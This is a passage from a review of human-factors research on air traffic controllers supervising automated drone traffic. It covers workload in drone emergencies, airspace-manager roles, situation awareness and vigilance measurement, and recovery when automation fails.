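Now suppose that the drone traffic system makes all 12 interventions itself. Occupancy falls back to 50%. Then one drone has an emergency that the software cannot resolve, and the controller has to spend two full minutes on it at once:

| Assumed case | Work in ten minutes | Average occupancy | Occupancy in the busiest two minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crewed traffic only | 300 seconds | 50% | 50% |
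| Plus 12 drone interventions, evenly spread | 420 seconds | 70% | 70% |
| Plus one two-minute drone emergency | 420 seconds | 70% | 150% |

The last two rows have the same average, but in the last row the controller has three minutes of work to do in two minutes, so some of it has to wait or a colleague has to take it over. If such an emergency happens once a week, average workload over the week is hardly higher than with no drones. Automation tends to produce this pattern because it removes the frequent, predictable tasks first and leaves the rare ones that its designers could not foresee or did not trust it with.

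### Three kinds of drone emergency

When a drone loses its control link, it follows a programmed plan. *ATC Human Factors Involved in RPAS Contingency Management in Non-Segregated Airspace* (2023), from the Technical University of Catalonia, proposes a procedure for large remotely piloted aircraft in controlled airspace, based on the international rules for radio failure. The aircraft keeps its last speed and height for a few minutes while the pilot tries to restore the link and the controller clears the traffic ahead. It then flies to a holding point near its landing site and waits there for 30 minutes before landing. The controller cannot change any of this, so they have to move other aircraft out of the drone's way.

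After an engine failure, the remote pilot can usually still talk to the controller, but they have less time. Most remotely piloted aircraft have a single engine, which also drives the generator, so when it fails the aircraft has to glide and its systems run on battery power. The controller has to keep its path to an emergency landing site clear, and the pilot may have to change the site on the way down.

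Controllers may get the least warning when a drone leaves its authorised route or airspace. European researchers who have simulated such cases distinguish contingencies, which someone can resolve within a few minutes, from emergencies, which need a response in seconds.

### One large drone among ordinary traffic

The Catalan team tested the first two kinds with six controllers. Three Spanish controllers took part throughout, and one each from Italy, Germany and Portugal joined some of the sessions. All had more than ten years' experience, but none had handled this type of aircraft. The traffic came from 30 August 2013, one of the busiest days of that decade. The researchers added one drone to it, either an MQ-9 on a surveillance flight near the Balearic Islands or a Global Hawk flying from Hamburg to monitor volcanic ash around Iceland. These are large aircraft that the controller directs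 by radio like any other flight, so the study provides little evidence about swarms of delivery drones.

The researchers ran 52simulations over 30 months for the part of the project that dealt with emergencies. The aircraft lost its engine in some simulations and its control link in others. In half of the emergency scenarios, the controller also received the aircraft's "flight intent", its predicted path over the next few legs, by data link. The researchers used further simulations without emergencies for comparison.

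Adding one remotely piloted aircraft that flew as planned did not raise NASA-TLX ratings significantly. When the aircraft had an emergency, ratings of mental demand, time pressure, effort and frustration rose significantly, and controllers rated their own performance lower. ISA ratings stayed low, between 1.4 and 2.4 in most emergency scenarios, with an average maximum of 2.64 when the link failed and flight intent was available. While the aircraft was in the sector, ISA ratings were typically only 0.2 to 0.3 points above the average for the whole run. The Catalan researchers concluded that the increase in workload was reasonable and manageable.

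That conclusion holds for one drone and a controller with spare capacity. A peer reviewer of the Catalan study pointed out that acceptable ISA scores are around three and that a score of one means underuse, which should also be avoided. Controllers who report around two can take on an emergency, but the same emergency in a sector near its limit could have a very different effect. The lack of a significant difference in the flights without an emergency also does not prove that the extra aircraft added no workload, particularly with so few controllers.

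Practice may also have hidden part of the effect. Controllers gave much higher ISA workload ratings in the first series of flights without emergencies than they later gave during emergencies such as an engine failure. The researchers attributed this mainly to growing familiarity with the displays and traffic flows.

The same reviewer asked what was special about a drone emergency, since crewed aircraft also lose engines and radios. The study had no crewed emergency for comparison. One difference was that controllers did not know what the MQ-9 would do next when it lost its link and they had no flight intent. Its route crossed two busy arrival and departure flows, so they diverted all the traffic around it. Flight intent allowed them to divert traffic more efficiently, but the scenarios with it were also rated as more demanding, perhaps because controllers had one more source of information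 to check. Flight intent was less useful for the Global Hawk's long descent because it did not include the heights at points along the way.

The researchers used CAPAN to calculate the task load of the ordinary traffic, but they knew of no method for calculating the task load of an emergency. The occupancy formula therefore works best for routine traffic, which automation is meant to take over, and worst for emergencies, where tasks such as working out where an unresponsive aircraft is going have no standard duration.

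Controllers gave a less favourable account of earlier flights with real drones. *Human Factor Impact Assessment of RPAS Integration into Non-segregated Airspace* (Fresno, Escribano and colleagues, 2016) describes two Spanish projects that used fixed-wing drones of about 10 and 50 kilograms. Crews simulated the loss of the data link, satellite navigation and part of the engine power. In one flight, the drone lost its link and came into conflict with a crewed aircraft, which the controller told to climb 1,000 feet. Controllers perceived their workload as high, and Fresno and colleagues called it a limiting factor for bringing drones into ordinary airspace in the short term. But they also wrote that a proper workload analysis had not been possible, because few aircraft took part and there was no comparison flight. The experienced controllers' perceptions are a reason for caution, but they cannot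 be compared with the Catalan ratings.

### Giving the boundary to someone else

Controllers do not normally direct drones in U-space, but a drone emergency can still add to their work. If a drone has to leave its airspace, part of the controller's airspace must temporarily become drone airspace, and the controller has to keep crewed aircraft out of it.

Changing sector boundaries can add to controllers' workload even without drones. In *Effect of Dynamic Sector Boundary Changes on Air Traffic Controllers*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2010) changed the boundaries between sectors of crewed traffic during a simulation and found that workload ratings rose by 16.9%.

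One possible remedy is to have another person manage the boundary. Teutsch, Petersen and colleagues tested this in a simulation of Rotterdam The Hague Airport, reported in the 2023 conference paper *On the Impact of UAS Contingencies on ATC Operations in Shared Airspace*. One controller ran the tower, another handled approaches, and a third person served as airspace manager, called the DAR Manager after dynamic airspace reconfiguration. The simulation had 14 departures and 15 arrivals an hour, and about a quarter of the traffic flew under visual flight rules. In a Delft experiment, *Exploring the Limits of Uncrewed and Crewed Air Traffic Segregation*, ten tower controllers managed the boundary themselves.

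The researchers simulated four missions that went wrong:

- A drone inspecting the runway broke down and landed on it.
- A passenger in an air taxi crossing the airport fell ill, and the air taxi had to land on the apron.
- A drone photographing a motorway had a system failure and had to leave its airspace.
- A rescue drone needed a corridor through the approach area.

In the comparison runs, the people in charge of the drones telephoned their requests to the tower or approach controller. In the other runs, the requests went to the manager's screen. The manager could see the drones, which the two controllers could not, and could change the requested area, its height limits and its timing. The manager then sent the proposal to the controllers' displays and usually discussed it with them briefly over an intercom. Once they agreed, the controllers moved their aircraft out of the way and the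 manager activated the change.

The controllers rated their workload about the same with and without the manager. Average ratings were slightly lower with the manager, especially for the approach controller, who had the most to do. In some scenarios the tower controller could stop operations, while the approach controller was left with a line of aircraft that could not land. No run had a loss of separation, but the researchers had to assume the minimum distances between aircraft and drone airspace because no official minimum exists.

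This is modest support for the extra role. Teutsch and colleagues do not state how many controllers took part, and they present the workload ratings only in a chart. The chart is labelled NASA-TLX, but the description of the method names the Bedford scale. The runs with and without the manager took place on different days, in an order that the researchers could not balance, so practice could account for a small difference. In the runs with the manager, new displays also replaced the telephone, and they could account for even a clear improvement.

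### What the extra person costs

The manager and the controllers took one to two minutes to assess a request and discuss it. The controllers then needed a few more minutes to prepare their traffic. The manager handled part of that first stage alone, but a controller involved for the full two minutes would spend as much time on it as on the 12 drone interventions in the occupancy example.

The extra role therefore works only with several minutes' notice. When a drone had already crossed the boundary, the manager had no time to negotiate and could only activate the change. Teutsch and colleagues recommend that the system alert the affected controllers directly when this happens.

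The simulation also left out part of the coordination by assuming that the drone side would always accept the manager's changes. In their 2024 follow-up paper, *Dynamic Airspace Re-configuration for Manned and Unmanned Operations in Shared Airspace*, Teutsch and Petersen call this unrealistic because a drone may not be ready to leave an area in time. The paper contains no new experiment. Teutsch and Petersen explain that the project created the manager role to keep these tasks away from controllers already affected by the airspace change. They list clear urgency levels for requests among the improvements still needed, because managers found it hard to tell whether there was enough time to coordinate a request. They also expected automation to replace some of the talking.

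The next version of the concept dropped most of the negotiation. The manager now accepts or rejects a request and gives a reason, and drone operators whose request is rejected have to submit a new plan.

### Twelve minutes' notice, or none

After a first trial near Amsterdam Schiphol, Teutsch, Petersen and colleagues were confident that the new version needed only minor refinements before flight tests (*Dynamic Airspace Re-configuration for Tactical Drone Mission Changes*, 2025). The final trial in January 2026 was less encouraging.

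That trial, reported in *UAS In-flight Mission Changes* (Teutsch, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026), simulated navy drones over the North Sea that suddenly had to move to airspace beneath an arrival route. An airspace manager worked with two approach controllers, one who brought in the arrivals from the west and south and one who lined them up for the runway. The simulation had 24 to 32 arrivals and 12 to 15 departures an hour. The researchers changed the drones' airspace with 12, 6 or 3 minutes' notice, or none.

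Without any drone airspace, the controllers rated their mental effort as little or some. With the changes, the controller for the western arrivals reported considerable effort, which increased with shorter notice of the changes and reached "extreme" with no notice. The manager's workload stayed low throughout. Controllers appreciated the manager's help, but Teutsch and colleagues concluded that it did not reduce the western controller's workload enough.

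The division of work explains much of this. A manager can assess a request and warn the controller, but only the controller talking to the pilots can turn their aircraft away. In this trial the manager accepted every request, so the controller always had to make room. With less notice, the controller has to move the same aircraft in less time, which creates a peak in occupancy.

The researchers judged that changes with about ten minutes' notice were manageable, though workload was high, and that changes with less than six minutes' notice were poorly supported. They recommend treating a change as a contingency if the manager cannot assess and accept it at least ten minutes before activation. In the 2024 version of the concept, Teutsch and Petersen described a caution at least two minutes before a change, so that aircraft could leave the area in time. Controllers who have to clear airliners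 out of an area evidently need several times as long.

In separate runs, a drone left its airspace without permission and an alert appeared on the controllers' displays. The western controller reported considerable effort, rising to great effort when the alert came only as the drone crossed the boundary. An alert set to appear 20 seconds before the crossing did not solve the problem, because both the controller and the manager barely noticed the drone among the other traffic. The researchers recommend at least 30 seconds' warning.

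These ratings come from very few people. Each participant stayed in one of three working positions, so the rise from considerable to extreme effort may reflect one controller's experience. The trial also had no runs with drones but without a manager, so it cannot show how much higher the western controller's workload would have been without one. It does show that low workload in one position does not mean workload is low in the next.

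The participants said that, with enough notice, an existing planner or supervisor who knew the approach area in detail could do the manager's job after a few days' training. Units without such a position would need another experienced person, although the manager had little to do even when the controller they were meant to relieve was working at the limit.

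## Situation awareness and vigilance while monitoring automation

A controller who reports a comfortable workload may still not know what the traffic is doing. In *Divergence in situation awareness and workload*, Endsley, Dixon and colleagues (2024) studied people operating unmanned vehicles on an inspection task. Situation awareness fell by about 20% as workload rose. But for 30% of the participants, awareness was unrelated to either of the two workload measures, and for another 50% it was related to only one. Workload ratings such as those from the Catalan and North Sea simulations therefore cannot replace a test of what the controller knew.

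### Three levels of awareness, two kinds of traffic

Most researchers use a definition of situation awareness by Mica Endsley, a US engineer. *A Review of Situation Awareness Assessment Approaches in Aviation Environments* (Nguyen, Lim and colleagues, 2018) explains its three levels, which are perception, comprehension and projection.

Suppose an ambulance helicopter asks to fly low across the control zone. Two drones are inspecting cranes in a harbour on its route, and the drone traffic system starts to move them aside. For the controller, perception means noticing the positions and heights of all three aircraft. Comprehension means recognising that the drones' heights overlap the helicopter's, and that one drone has turned because the software is clearing the way. Projection means working out that both drones will be out of the way when the helicopter reaches the harbour in two minutes.

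The controller gets most of their picture of the helicopter from directing it. They choose the route, give it to the pilot, hear the readback and check on the display that the pilot complies. Each step gives them a reason to look at the helicopter and something to remember about it. The software directs the drones, and the controller takes no part in any of these steps.

Perception can fail when a drone's route changes because no radio call draws the controller's attention to it. A missed turn is even harder to notice because the drone stays on the same line. Comprehension fails when the controller sees a drone turn but cannot tell whether the software rerouted it, the operator changed the mission or the control link failed. It also fails when the controller is wrong about who is directing the drone. Projection is difficult even for a controller who understands the present situation, because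 the drone's next turn depends on a plan inside the software. The controller can predict the helicopter's path more easily because it follows the controller's own plan.

Such failures occurred in De Rooij's experiments with airliners. The controller who lost a flight in the "sea of blue aircraft" had not perceived it. The controllers who could not explain why an automated flight had failed to climb had perceived the problem but not comprehended it.

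### Testing what a controller knows

The most direct test of situation awareness is the freeze probe. Researchers stop the simulation at an unpredictable moment, blank the displays and ask questions, then compare the answers with the true state of the traffic. In the harbour example, they might ask which drone is closest to the helicopter, why it turned and whether it will be clear in two minutes. The best-known freeze probe is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT).

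Kaber and Endsley (1997) tested ten levels of automation in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*. Thirty students had to eliminate coloured boxes before the boxes reached the centre of a screen. In the trials that tested awareness, the researchers froze the simulation three times in ten minutes.

Answers to freeze probes can be scored as right or wrong, but the probes may partly test memory. A controller at work does not need to remember a drone's exact height if they can see it at a glance on the display. Researchers also cannot freeze live traffic.

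Real-time probes are questions asked while the simulation keeps running and the displays stay visible. In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), the participant accepts each question when ready, and researchers measure the speed and accuracy of the answer. Someone who knows where to look will answer quickly even without having memorised the information. But a question about a drone also reminds the controller to look at it. Participants can put off questions until they are less busy, so their scores may partly reflect workload.

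Self-ratings are the easiest method to use. After the run, participants rate their own awareness, usually with the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART). However, people cannot report what they do not know they missed, so a controller who never noticed that a drone had left its route has no reason to give a low rating. People also tend to rate their awareness highly when the run went well, even if they were lucky.

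*Measuring Situation Awareness*, a 2026 review of 14 earlier reviews, compares the methods. Freeze probes detected the difference in awareness that researchers expected in 85.5% of 152 studies, and in 94% of the 64 studies that used the method as intended. For SPAM, the figure was 64%. These percentages assume that the expected differences were real, so they indicate how sensitive a method is but don't prove that it measures only awareness. Freezing seems to cause little disruption. None of the 11 studies that checked whether SAGAT harmed performance or workload found that it did, while six of 15 SPAM studies found harm.

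In the same review, most studies found no significant correlation between self-ratings on SART and either kind of probe, but some found that SART scores rose with people's confidence and with their NASA-TLX workload ratings. Researchers still use SART. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026), 18 people monitored ground and aerial vehicles, then rated their awareness with SART and their workload with NASA-TLX. Any correlation between the two sets of scores could come partly from the questionnaires rather than from a link between awareness and workload.

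In mixed traffic, the most useful questions concern drones that could affect the controller's next decision. If researchers ask for the position of every drone, a controller who sensibly ignores the drones far from any crewed aircraft will score poorly. Asking only about crewed aircraft will not show whether the controller is aware of the drones.

### Does better awareness mean better performance?

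Lack of awareness is easy to find after an accident because the investigator already knows what the crew should have noticed. *Effect of task interruption on the situation awareness of air traffic controllers* cites research that attributed 88% of major airlines' accidents involving human error to problems with situation awareness. That figure leaves out the flights on which a crew missed something and landed safely, which nobody counts.

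Studies that measure both awareness and performance find a weaker link. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, reports a moderate positive association. Published estimates may also be too high. In *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification* (2020), Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues criticise an earlier synthesis by Endsley for selecting results by statistical significance, which inflates the average effect.

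Jamieson and Skraaning go further, reporting that human factors models were of little use for predicting performance in twenty years of realistic simulator studies of complex process control. Their objection applies to some extent to tower control, where experts also do complex work with familiar equipment. Situation awareness remains relevant, but a low score on a freeze probe is not enough to predict that a controller will fail.

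### Why watching leaves a weaker picture than directing

Endsley and Kiris (1995) give the standard account of the out-of-the-loop problem in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*. They automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that makes decisions from stored knowledge, and then had the system fail. Participants with low situation awareness took longer to decide what to do after the failure. How much awareness participants lost depended heavily on how much control they had when working with the system.

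Endsley and Kiris concluded that passive information processing was the most likely cause of the lower situation awareness in their experiment. They also considered whether people watched less carefully because they trusted the system or found it hard to stay attentive, and whether the automation changed the feedback people received.

*Humanwashing* (2026) argues that the "loop" in Endsley and Kiris's account mainly concerns information rather than control. A controller handling drone traffic can leave the routing to software and still be well informed about it, while one who approves every route without studying it is formally in the loop but may know little about the traffic.

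Kaber and Endsley distinguish active from passive work. A person in direct control plans, makes decisions, selects a response and carries it out, while a monitor mainly scans information. To turn a helicopter, for example, the controller has to compare its path with others, imagine the result of a turn and remember to check it. Someone who watches software turn a drone can skip these steps. This difference does not depend on boredom or tiredness, so a monitor's situation awareness could be weaker from the first minute.

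Several experiments with controllers, reviewed in *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017), fit this account. In one, by Endsley and Rodgers, controllers who passively watched recorded traffic were poor at detecting conflicts. In another, by Willems and Truitt, passive controllers answered questions about the traffic more slowly, and they recalled less as traffic increased. However, watching a recording is an imperfect substitute for supervising, because the viewer can't intervene and isn't responsible for the outcome.

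A more direct comparison involved 18 controllers in a simulation of "free flight", a proposal to give pilots more freedom to choose their routes. The controllers detected conflicts less well when they monitored traffic passively than when they actively controlled it, and heavy traffic also made detection worse. The aircraft they monitored had pilots, so applying these results to drones is an inference.

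Automation can also hide the early signs of trouble. In a case that Kaber and Endsley describe, one engine of a Boeing 747 gradually failed over the Pacific while the autopilot compensated with the rudder. The pilot didn't know until the autopilot failed, and the aircraft then stalled and fell thousands of feet. Drone software could hide a fault in the same way, for example by correcting for a weak motor until the drone can no longer hold its route.

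Automation can still improve normal performance. Kaber and Endsley's students missed the most boxes when they did everything by hand. But automation can weaken the operator's situation awareness at the same time, so an organisation that looks only at normal results may not notice the loss until something fails.

### Trust, wandering thoughts and time on watch

People also monitor less when the automation rarely fails. A controller who has checked a drone's route a thousand times and found nothing wrong may reasonably check less often and spend the time on other aircraft. But the rare failure looks like every other flight until someone checks. *From Here to Autonomy* (Endsley, 2017) calls this the automation conundrum: as automation becomes more reliable, the people overseeing it become less aware and less likely to be able to take over.

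Researchers call this kind of excessive trust complacency. Mosier and colleagues analyzed NASA's incident reports and found a probable lapse of vigilance in 77% of the incidents where they suspected over-reliance on automation, according to Gouraud and colleagues. Such reports cannot show how often people rely on automation without harm.

Gouraud and colleagues suggest that mind wandering, or thinking about matters unrelated to the task, may also contribute to the out-of-the-loop problem. Estimates of how much time people spend mind wandering range from 24 to 60%. In a simulator experiment by Casner and Schooler, pilots flew an approach and reported at set times what they were thinking about. At higher levels of automation, pilots who had no tasks to perform with the system tended to think about unrelated things instead of planning ahead. Gouraud and colleagues propose that complacency frees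 mental capacity for these thoughts, but they accept that mind wandering could instead contribute to complacency. The role of mind wandering in causing the out-of-the-loop problem remains a hypothesis.

Vigilance is the ability to stay attentive and detect rare events over a long period. Its decline over time, called the vigilance decrement, has been known since the 1940s, when Norman Mackworth had people watch a radar-like display for infrequent signals. Their detection fell markedly within the first 30 minutes, according to *Wearable Sensor Fusion for Psychophysiological Arousal Recognition in Air Traffic Control*, and many later experiments have found the same pattern.

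The vigilance decrement has two main explanations. Arousal theories attribute it to the body and brain becoming less active during a monotonous task, while resource theories attribute it to the demands of sustained attention, which uses up mental capacity. If low arousal is the cause, some crewed traffic should help by keeping the tower controller active, but if monitoring exhausts a limited capacity, handling crewed traffic will use capacity needed to monitor the drones.

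Laboratory figures may understate how often controllers would miss failures in very reliable software. Gouraud and colleagues cite an experiment in which people detected a lower share of signals when signals were less likely. A laboratory participant may see several targets in half an hour, whereas a controller might work for months without seeing a serious routing failure. However, controllers have training, colleagues and alarms that Mackworth's volunteers lacked.

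### Reading vigilance from the brain

A control unit's records do not show a lapse of attention unless something goes wrong. Sebastiani, Di Flumeri and colleagues (2020), in *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment*, tried to detect falling vigilance with electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp.

The researchers first tested 13 students in a laboratory. In ten-minute sessions, the students pressed the space bar whenever a red circle appeared. They reacted significantly more slowly in the ninth minute than in the first, so the researchers labelled the first minute high vigilance and the ninth low vigilance. The researchers then trained a statistical model to distinguish the two from the strength of certain brain rhythms. The model's vigilance index fell as reaction times rose, but the correlation was weak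 (−0.24).

The second experiment used professional Italian controllers. The method description gives 14 volunteers but the summary gives ten, and the statistical tests are consistent with ten. The controllers supervised highly automated arrivals and departures based on real traffic at Munich, with instructions to intervene only if aircraft lost separation. In a 15-minute calibration run, the researchers asked two questions about the traffic during the first five minutes, and after that the controllers only watched. To train the program, the researchers labelled the first five minutes as high vigilance and the last five as low. They then tested it on two 45-minute runs, where it distinguished vigilance levels with up to 84% accuracy.

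The 84% measures how often the program classified vigilance correctly, not how many missed conflicts it predicted. The students' reaction times showed that their performance declined, but Sebastiani and colleagues defined the controllers' vigilance by time and the two early questions. The program may therefore have detected anything that changes during a monotonous run, including fatigue, posture or a drifting signal. The 84% is also a maximum, from the best-performing cut-off, and guessing between two equally common states would be right half the time.

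In one of the long runs, the automation gave tasks back to the controller when the EEG signals indicated low vigilance. The vigilance index still fell significantly over the run, as it did with constant automation. Either the extra work did not stop vigilance from falling, or the index partly measured how long the controller had been working.

The experiment provides stronger evidence about the equipment. The brain rhythms that separated early from late periods in the laboratory also separated them in the controller simulation. Using only two EEG channels reduced accuracy by 4 to 17% in that simulation, which suggests that a practical sensor would not need a full cap of electrodes.

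### What the 2026 review found outside the laboratory

In *Vigilance decrements in air traffic control as an aviation safety risk*, Aich, El Aoufi and Moussa (2026) reviewed 34 studies of how to measure or predict vigilance, including the one by Sebastiani and colleagues. They rated 17 as high quality, 15 as medium and two as low. They found good evidence that physiological signals change with vigilance or time on task under controlled conditions, but little evidence that anyone could use these signals to monitor a working controller.

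Most of the studies had between 10 and 30 participants, and about two thirds used professional controllers. Twenty studies trained computer models, with reported accuracies from 64 to 100%. The accuracies varied more because of differences in the tests than in the models. Researchers usually trained and tested a model on the same people, which makes the test easier because brain signals and eye movements differ from person to person. The 64% came from a harder test, which measured how well a model detected declining vigilance in people and a task that were not in its training data.

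The evidence also conflicts on how some physiological signals change with vigilance. Aich and colleagues link beta and gamma brain rhythms to higher alertness, but Sebastiani and colleagues found that both became stronger in the frontal region as students' vigilance fell. Studies of eye movements and heart rate often report that a measure was useful without saying whether it rose or fell, which is information a monitoring system needs before it can set an alarm.

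There is much less evidence from real operations. Aich and colleagues count four studies that used data from real shifts or realistic settings, although one of these is Sebastiani's simulation. Another linked controllers' alertness to actual incidents and traffic volumes but did not build a predictive model. The only model that the review lists with a field setting identified fatigue from facial video and radio speech with 98% accuracy, but the number of participants and the validation method were not reported. Aich and colleagues conclude that none of the studies validated a model for predicting vigilance on live operational data.

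The review sets four conditions for a usable system for detecting lapses. The system must work on people it was not trained on, and it must work during real shifts. Its developers must report how many lapses it catches and how often it gives false alarms, and they must specify what happens after an alarm. None of the 34 studies meets all four conditions.

A vigilance detector with high overall accuracy can still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose vigilance is low in 50 of 1,000 checks, and a detector is right 90% of the time whether vigilance is low or normal. It would catch 45 of the 50 lapses but also raise 95 false alarms in the other 950 checks. About two thirds of its alarms would be false, and supervisors would soon have reason to ignore them.

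Aich and colleagues did not register their review's plan in advance. They also did not search the main engineering and computing databases, IEEE Xplore and the ACM Digital Library, so they may have missed relevant systems. But their main criticism is based on the absence of field validation across 34 studies, and a few overlooked simulator experiments would not change it.

None of the studies covered urban air mobility. Six concerned remote towers, where controllers watch an airport through cameras. Aich and colleagues note that controllers in such towers risk underload and falling out of the loop, but they present this as an observation, not a confirmed effect.

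### Alert, but looking at the airliners

Supervising mixed traffic is less monotonous than the monitoring tasks in most vigilance experiments because controllers still have crewed aircraft to direct. Radio calls and decisions about these aircraft could keep controllers alert and leave less time for mind-wandering, but they also give controllers a reason to look away from the drones.

Gouraud and colleagues describe an experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues in which people who were not pilots worked on a flight simulation with three tasks: tracking a target, managing fuel and monitoring the engines. Participants who monitored the engines by hand detected more than 70% of the faults. When automation monitored the engines and participants had to notice when it failed, detection dropped substantially if they also did the tracking and fuel tasks by hand, but not if supervising the automation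 was their only task.

A tower controller who directs airliners and supervises drone software is in a similar position to the people with three tasks. Airliner pilots need answers, and a mistake with an airliner has immediate consequences, while the drones usually need no intervention. The controllers in De Rooij's study said they paid less attention to automated flights, which were airliners in the same sector as the flights they controlled themselves.

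There is direct evidence that manual tasks can draw attention away from automation, but it comes from non-pilots doing a simplified task. The prediction that tower controllers would miss a wayward drone for the same reason is an inference. Segregating drones from crewed aircraft could weaken the effect, because most drones would never come near a crewed aircraft and the controller could safely ignore them. More drones and rarer failures could strengthen it.

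The distinction also affects which remedy would help. More work might help a bored controller, but it would leave one who is already busy with airliners even less time to look at the drones. Aich and colleagues warn that current monitoring systems do not reliably distinguish underload from overload. An EEG index trained to recognise drowsiness could correctly show that a controller is alert even though they have not looked at the drones for five minutes. Eye tracking would show where they were looking, but Nguyen and colleagues point out that people can look straight at something without taking it in.

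To separate the two effects, researchers would need to vary the amount of crewed traffic, introduce a few unexpected drone deviations and use freeze probes to ask about both kinds of aircraft. The runs would also need to be long enough for vigilance to fall. In *Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer*, a controller simulation published in May 2026, each phase of automation lasted eight minutes. That is long enough to compare ways of working, but Mackworth's observers took up to half an hour to show a marked decline.

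## Taking over when the automation fails

A controller can lose track of the drones without causing problems while the software works. When it fails, the controller has to take over its tasks, which researchers call "return to manual". According to *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), no system in operational use automates controllers' decisions. The evidence on such takeovers therefore comes from simulations, most of them with student participants.

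### The steps of a takeover

If the Rotterdam drone flies straight on towards the final approach when the software should have turned it away, the controller must first notice, then work out whether the software has failed, the control link is down or the turn is due later. Next, they choose what to do. A geofence will not help if the fault lies in the software that has to respond to it, so they may decide to break off the airliner's landing. They then call the airliner's pilot and listen to the readback. Finally, they check that the airliner is climbing and that the drone has not turned the same way.

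In this example, the controller takes over the task of keeping the two aircraft apart. They can't direct the drone, so they direct the other aircraft.

A takeover can fail at any of these steps, and the remedy depends on which one. *Eye-tracking metrics for estimating workload and characterizing errors in conflict detection* reports a simulation in which most errors in two-aircraft conflicts occurred because participants had not noticed the conflict. With three aircraft, they noticed it but failed to work out a solution. An alarm would help people notice a conflict but do little to help them solve it.

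In 2009, the automatic flight system on Air France flight 447 handed control to the crew over the Atlantic shortly after it detected faulty airspeed readings, and the aircraft stalled and crashed. *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* describes loss of skill as a key factor, and the accident report listed the lack of training in manual flying at high altitude among the causes. People may also need time to regain their normal performance after they take control. Drivers who had taken over from automated cars have needed another 15 to 25 seconds to drive normally again.

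### The lumberjack hypothesis

According to the lumberjack hypothesis, the more of a task a machine does, the better the results while it works and the worse people cope when it fails. The name comes from the idea that taller trees fall harder. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) starts from this hypothesis, whose main support is a 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues.

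The meta-analysis combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. Few reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the versions of the automation in each experiment twice, once by degree and once by results, with ties where the differences in results were not significant. Kendall's tau measures how well two such rankings agree, from −1 (exactly opposite) to +1 (identical).

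| Measure | Experiments | Average tau with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as rated by participants | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The workload result narrowly missed statistical significance. Because tau is based on rankings, it measures how consistently performance got worse, not by how many seconds or errors. Five of the nine experiments on failures found worse recovery with more automation.

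The trade-off looked sharpest between automation that analyses information and automation that selects an action. In the six experiments that compared versions on either side of this boundary, tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for recovery. Only two of the six measured recovery, so the second figure is based on very little evidence. The researchers attribute the trade-off to people keeping a better picture of the situation when they choose actions themselves. They advise keeping people involved in decisions wherever recovery from failures is a serious concern. Software that reroutes drones without approval goes well beyond analysing information.

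The cliff-edge principle that de Rooij draws on leads to almost the opposite advice, because *To automate or not to automate advocating the cliff edge principle* rejects any sharing of a task between person and machine. Both positions imply that nobody should have to take over a highly automated task at short notice, but under the cliff-edge principle the drone software would have to be able to get the drones to safety after its own failures.

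### The dispute about experts

Only three of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis used experts in the task. In one of the three, *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, Metzger and Parasuraman gave experienced controllers a decision aid for conflicts between aircraft. The meta-analysis gives this experiment a tau of zero on every measure, including recovery from failure.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the trade-off hypothesis with licensed crews who carried out realistic procedures in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. Contrary to the hypothesis, the crews' situation awareness rose with more automation, and the degree of automation had no effect on their workload or how they handled failures. In a separate exchange, Jamieson and Skraaning argue that complex systems differ from simple ones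 in kind, not just in degree, which would make laboratory tasks a poor guide to control rooms.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, replied that the experiment had tested a plant failure rather than an automation failure. A valve in the simulated plant failed to close while the automated procedures went on working. Automation that still works may well help a crew deal with a broken valve, and more automation may help more. Wickens and colleagues also objected that the awareness test covered which readings were important, not their current values. The crews' own ratings did show more out-of-the-loop problems with more automation. With eight crews in each test order, the experiment may have been too small to detect a difference in performance.

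The objection about the valve is strong, and it matters for drones. If a drone's motor fails while the traffic software is working, the software can predict where the drone will come down and move others out of the way, so more automation could make the controller's job easier. The lumberjack hypothesis instead concerns cases where the software itself fails to reroute a drone. But the reply shows only that the nuclear experiment was a poor test. It gives no evidence that experts recover worse, and Wickens and colleagues accept that the question is open for complex work.

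### Six missed conflicts

Griffiths and colleagues made the automation itself fail. They tested 204 students at the University of Western Australia, half with a lower degree of automation and half with a higher one. The students had 25 minutes of instruction, 30 minutes of manual practice and five minutes of training on their version of the automation. They then completed three half-hour scenarios in a simulated en-route sector, which typically contained eight aircraft. They accepted flights into the sector, handed them off as they left and had to prevent conflicts, in which two aircraft would come within five nautical miles and 1,000 feet of each other.

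The lower-degree version highlighted every pair of aircraft at the same height on converging paths, and the student had to judge which pairs would conflict and which would narrowly miss. The higher-degree version resolved conflicts by itself. As soon as the student accepted the second aircraft of a pair, the automation moved one of them up 1,000 feet and logged the change.

Each student faced 30 conflicts. The automation responded correctly to 24 and missed the other six, two per scenario, which were the same in both groups. It gave no warning when it missed one, so the student had to find the conflict unaided and then click on both aircraft, after which one of them climbed.

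Students with the higher-degree version took 12.1 seconds longer on average to resolve the missed conflicts, but the number they resolved did not differ significantly. The times cover only resolved conflicts, so they leave out the worst cases, in which nobody intervened.

The difference between the groups was moderate compared with the variation among students, with a standardised effect of 0.46, which implies a standard deviation of about 26 seconds. If the times followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen student from the higher-degree group would be slower than one from the lower-degree group about 63% of the time.

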